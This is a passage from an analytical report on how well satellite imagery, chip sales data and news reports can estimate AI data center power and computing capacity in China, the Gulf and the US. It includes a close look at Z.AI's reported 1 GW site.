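For simplicity, the calculation also assumes that errors in power, chips and occupancy are unrelated, that Cottier and Bye's interval includes all three, and that the factor of 1.4 applies to the campus as a whole. If the errors for the three running buildings were independent, they would partly cancel out, and power would account for only about 15% of the uncertainty. But Epoch AI used the same model on similar equipment, so the errors probably point in the same direction.

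If the right factor for China were 1.7 instead of 1.4, uncertainty about power alone would account for the whole published interval. Chips and occupancy would still add uncertainty, so the interval would be too narrow.

### When several sources are really one

Two sources are independent if an error in one wouldn't carry over to the other. The number of publications is a poor guide to this. A developer may put a figure in a press release, a local newspaper may print it, and a tender may repeat it as the size of the project. A database could then cite all three for what is still one developer's claim. The 100 MW figure for Ajman spread in much this way, through a utility's website and the trade press.

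One map can also take its data from another. Globaia's *The Build-out* charts the growth of AI data centers over time, but every figure in it comes from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two about a site adds no evidence.

Cooling equipment and chip sales are much better checks on each other, because an error in the cooling model doesn't change how many chips Huawei sold. At Horinger, the estimated power implied 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold at least that many. This only tests the number of chips and can't confirm which chips were in the buildings, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales data to decide that.

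Epoch AI has a similar problem with its own databases. It estimates how many chips xAI owns by analyzing xAI's data centers, and its figures for Amazon depend partly on its analysis of Amazon's sites. If it then used those totals to estimate how many chips are at the same sites, its reasoning would be circular. To avoid this, Epoch AI uses only the parts of its chip ownership data that don't depend on its site estimates.

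### How much of the world's capacity is on the map

Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, coverage had reached 46% by early December, across 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power.

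The last 13 sites raised coverage by only two percentage points. They may be smaller than the earlier ones, and the world's total capacity was growing at the same time. The 90% interval for coverage, 30% to 79%, is far wider than this change.

The share for China is lower. Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, and Huawei's Wuhu campus would bring the total to about 317,000 if it matches Horinger. The official national total for September 2026 equals about 2.6 million H100e, while ChinaTalk's chip count gives about 1.8 million inside China.

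| Campuses included | Share of official total | Share of chip count |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei | 9% | 13% |
| The same plus Wuhu | 12% | 18% |

The official total is the better basis for comparison because the chip count is several months older. Counting other Chinese sites would raise the share of the official total, but a site no bigger than Horinger would add at most about three percentage points. Reaching 46% would take about 11 more campuses of Horinger's size.

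A stricter size limit can't explain the gap, since Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. Its database also leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, with some exceptions, which may explain a little of the gap. Many of China's roughly 116,000 H800s probably went into those older data centers, but all the H800s together would equal about 4% of the official total.

The share of operating capacity covered in the Gulf is hard to calculate. Epoch AI's entry for Stargate UAE adds no operating capacity yet, so coverage is zero if only that site counts, and there is no good regional total to compare it with. The American licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain through 2025 add up to at most about 215,000 H100e, counting all of Microsoft's first 21,000 chips as H100s. Those licenses don't show how many chips the companies installed, and approved companies in the UAE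 no longer need them.

### Z.AI's reported gigawatt

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese AI developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had built a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips. That would be far larger than any operating Chinese site that Cottier and Bye describe. Either Epoch AI missed the site, or the reported size is misleading.

The reports about Z.AI's data center rely on fewer sources than their number suggests. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, who said the site was partly in operation, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. Z.AI didn't comment. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, also cites people familiar with the matter, who could include Bloomberg's source.

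Three Chinese reports contain almost the same sentence about the site: Luo's (2026) *Zhipu Acquires XCore Sigma and Launches 1 GW-Class Data Center*, TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Launches 1 GW Chinese Computing Center* and Wallstreetcn's *Zhipu Shares Rise as Much as 19%*. TMTPost credits the STAR Market Daily and Wallstreetcn credits Yicai, but the matching words suggest that all three come from one text. The Chinese phrase is also vague and could mean that the site is still under construction.

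If 1 GW is the total facility power, a full site would need a very large number of chips:

- IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 1,000 MW / 1.4 = about 714 MW
- Chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, as at Horinger: 714 MW / 1.5 kilowatts = about 476,000
- Computing capacity if they are Ascend 910Cs: 476,000 × 0.76 = about 362,000 H100e

With a four-month delay between sale and operation, chips running in July had to be sold by March. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by then, and Z.AI would have needed more than half of them to run a full gigawatt. Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu together would account for about another 40%, leaving very few for the rest of China. Bloomberg didn't name the chips, and Z.AI may have bought some from other Chinese manufacturers, but a full gigawatt in July is still very unlikely.

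The reported chip numbers also suggest that the operating site is much smaller. Bloomberg's source said Z.AI had several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. Five clusters of 10,000 chips would need about 75 MW of IT power, or 105 MW in total, and some of the clusters could be elsewhere. An unsigned brief, CFi's *Z.AI Completes 1-Gigawatt Data Center Using Only Chinese Chips* (2026), says the site has at least 10,000 chips so far. At 10,000 chips, the site would need about 21 MW in total, or 2% of a gigawatt.

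Cost is another reason for doubt. In Epoch AI's cost model, each gigawatt of IT power costs $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, so 714 MW would cost about $27 billion. Phoenix Technology, a Chinese news site, reported that Z.AI had raised billions of dollars by selling shares and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Construction is cheaper in China, but the servers and networks alone would cost about $19 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

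However, Z.AI may be renting space from an operator, as many Chinese internet companies do, rather than paying for the whole site. In that case, the gigawatt might be the planned size of the operator's campus, and the site could already be mapped under the operator's name.

Cottier and Bye published their Horinger analysis four months after the Z.AI report. They had searched China's major hubs and reviewed several of the largest candidates, and they named only the VNET and Wuhu campuses as likely to match or exceed Horinger. A full site would need about ten buildings, each with the average power of a Horinger building. Those would be hard to overlook in a searched area, but a partly filled first building would be much easier to miss, especially outside the hubs.

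Most plausibly, 1 GW is the site's planned size or power supply, and a much smaller part was running in July. The national total doesn't rule out a larger site, because about 2.3 million H100e in China are not assigned to any mapped site. Finding the site's location would help more than another news report, because a satellite image could then show how many buildings have cooling equipment.

The report was good for Z.AI's share price, which rose 37% that day after falling more than 40% over the previous week, according to Chang.

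### Small, leased and hidden capacity

Smaller data centers probably make up much of what is missing. Epoch AI says many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists mostly limits its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in ordinary commercial or industrial buildings.

The industry ministry's count of 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each gives an idea of how much such sites could add. A facility with 10,000 Ascend 910Cs needs only about 15 MW of IT power. If 48 of the 52 are still missing from the map, and each has just over 10,000 of these chips, then:

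- 48 × 10,000 × 0.76 = about 365,000 H100e, or 14% of the official total

Adding the four mapped campuses brings this to 26%. The remaining 74% must be in even smaller sites, in facilities with well over the 10,000-chip minimum, or in chips faster than the 910C.

When data halls are leased, analysts can often find the building and estimate its power, but they can't tell from the cooling equipment how several tenants divide the space. They may also count the same servers twice, once under the landlord's name and once under the tenant's. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" scheme, or something similar, to learn how China uses its computing power. Getting this information from companies that know their customers is more promising than trying to identify tenants from overhead images.

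Deliberate concealment is harder to assess, because no one can count the sites that remain hidden. A large data center is difficult to hide completely because it uses a lot of electricity and releases heat, but its purpose, user and chips are much easier to hide. An owner could also spread servers across many small buildings, though this would be somewhat less efficient. The known error rates come from sites whose owners weren't trying to mislead anyone, so they don't cover these cases. Owners can also exaggerate, for example by installing cooling units long before they have servers.

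### The dispute over satellite images

The Federation of American Scientists accepts part of Heim and Pilz's case from late 2024 because images can't show chips directly, but it argues that images can verify construction and support broad estimates of power. Epoch AI launched its database, which relies heavily on such images, a year after Heim and Pilz's assessment.

The later results support the reply on power capacity, at least for large sites with visible equipment. Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell Colossus apart from a 50 MW site or a gigawatt campus.

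An estimate based on the site's three substations was closer, at 308 MW compared with the 300 MW that xAI had requested. But it relied on the utility publishing the capacity of a similar substation, and a mapper in China or the Gulf may not have that figure.

Heim and Pilz's point about actual power consumption still holds. Images can show cooling units, but not how fast their fans are turning. If Horinger uses the usual 60 to 80% of its 170 MW IT capacity, it would draw 102 to 136 MW on average, and no image could show where in that range it falls.

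They were also largely right about chips. 404 Media quotes an Epoch AI note that 110,000 Nvidia GB200s were operating at one site. Epoch AI judged from an image that the turbines looked connected and little construction remained, but it also relied on earlier tweets by Elon Musk. Operators in China rarely provide chip counts.

Analysts also disagree about whether they can find data centers from images in the first place. The Federation of American Scientists doubts it, because many large buildings look generic. Epoch AI did find Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but it had already read that Amazon was building there. It looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Searching all of Inner Mongolia for a company with no familiar building design would be much harder.

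The evidence in favor of satellite images is not fully independent. Someone who worked on Epoch AI's database also wrote the Federation of American Scientists' study, and the power range for Colossus comes from Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has a separate data center model that uses satellite images, but it sells the model to companies, so the public can't compare it with Epoch AI's database site by site.
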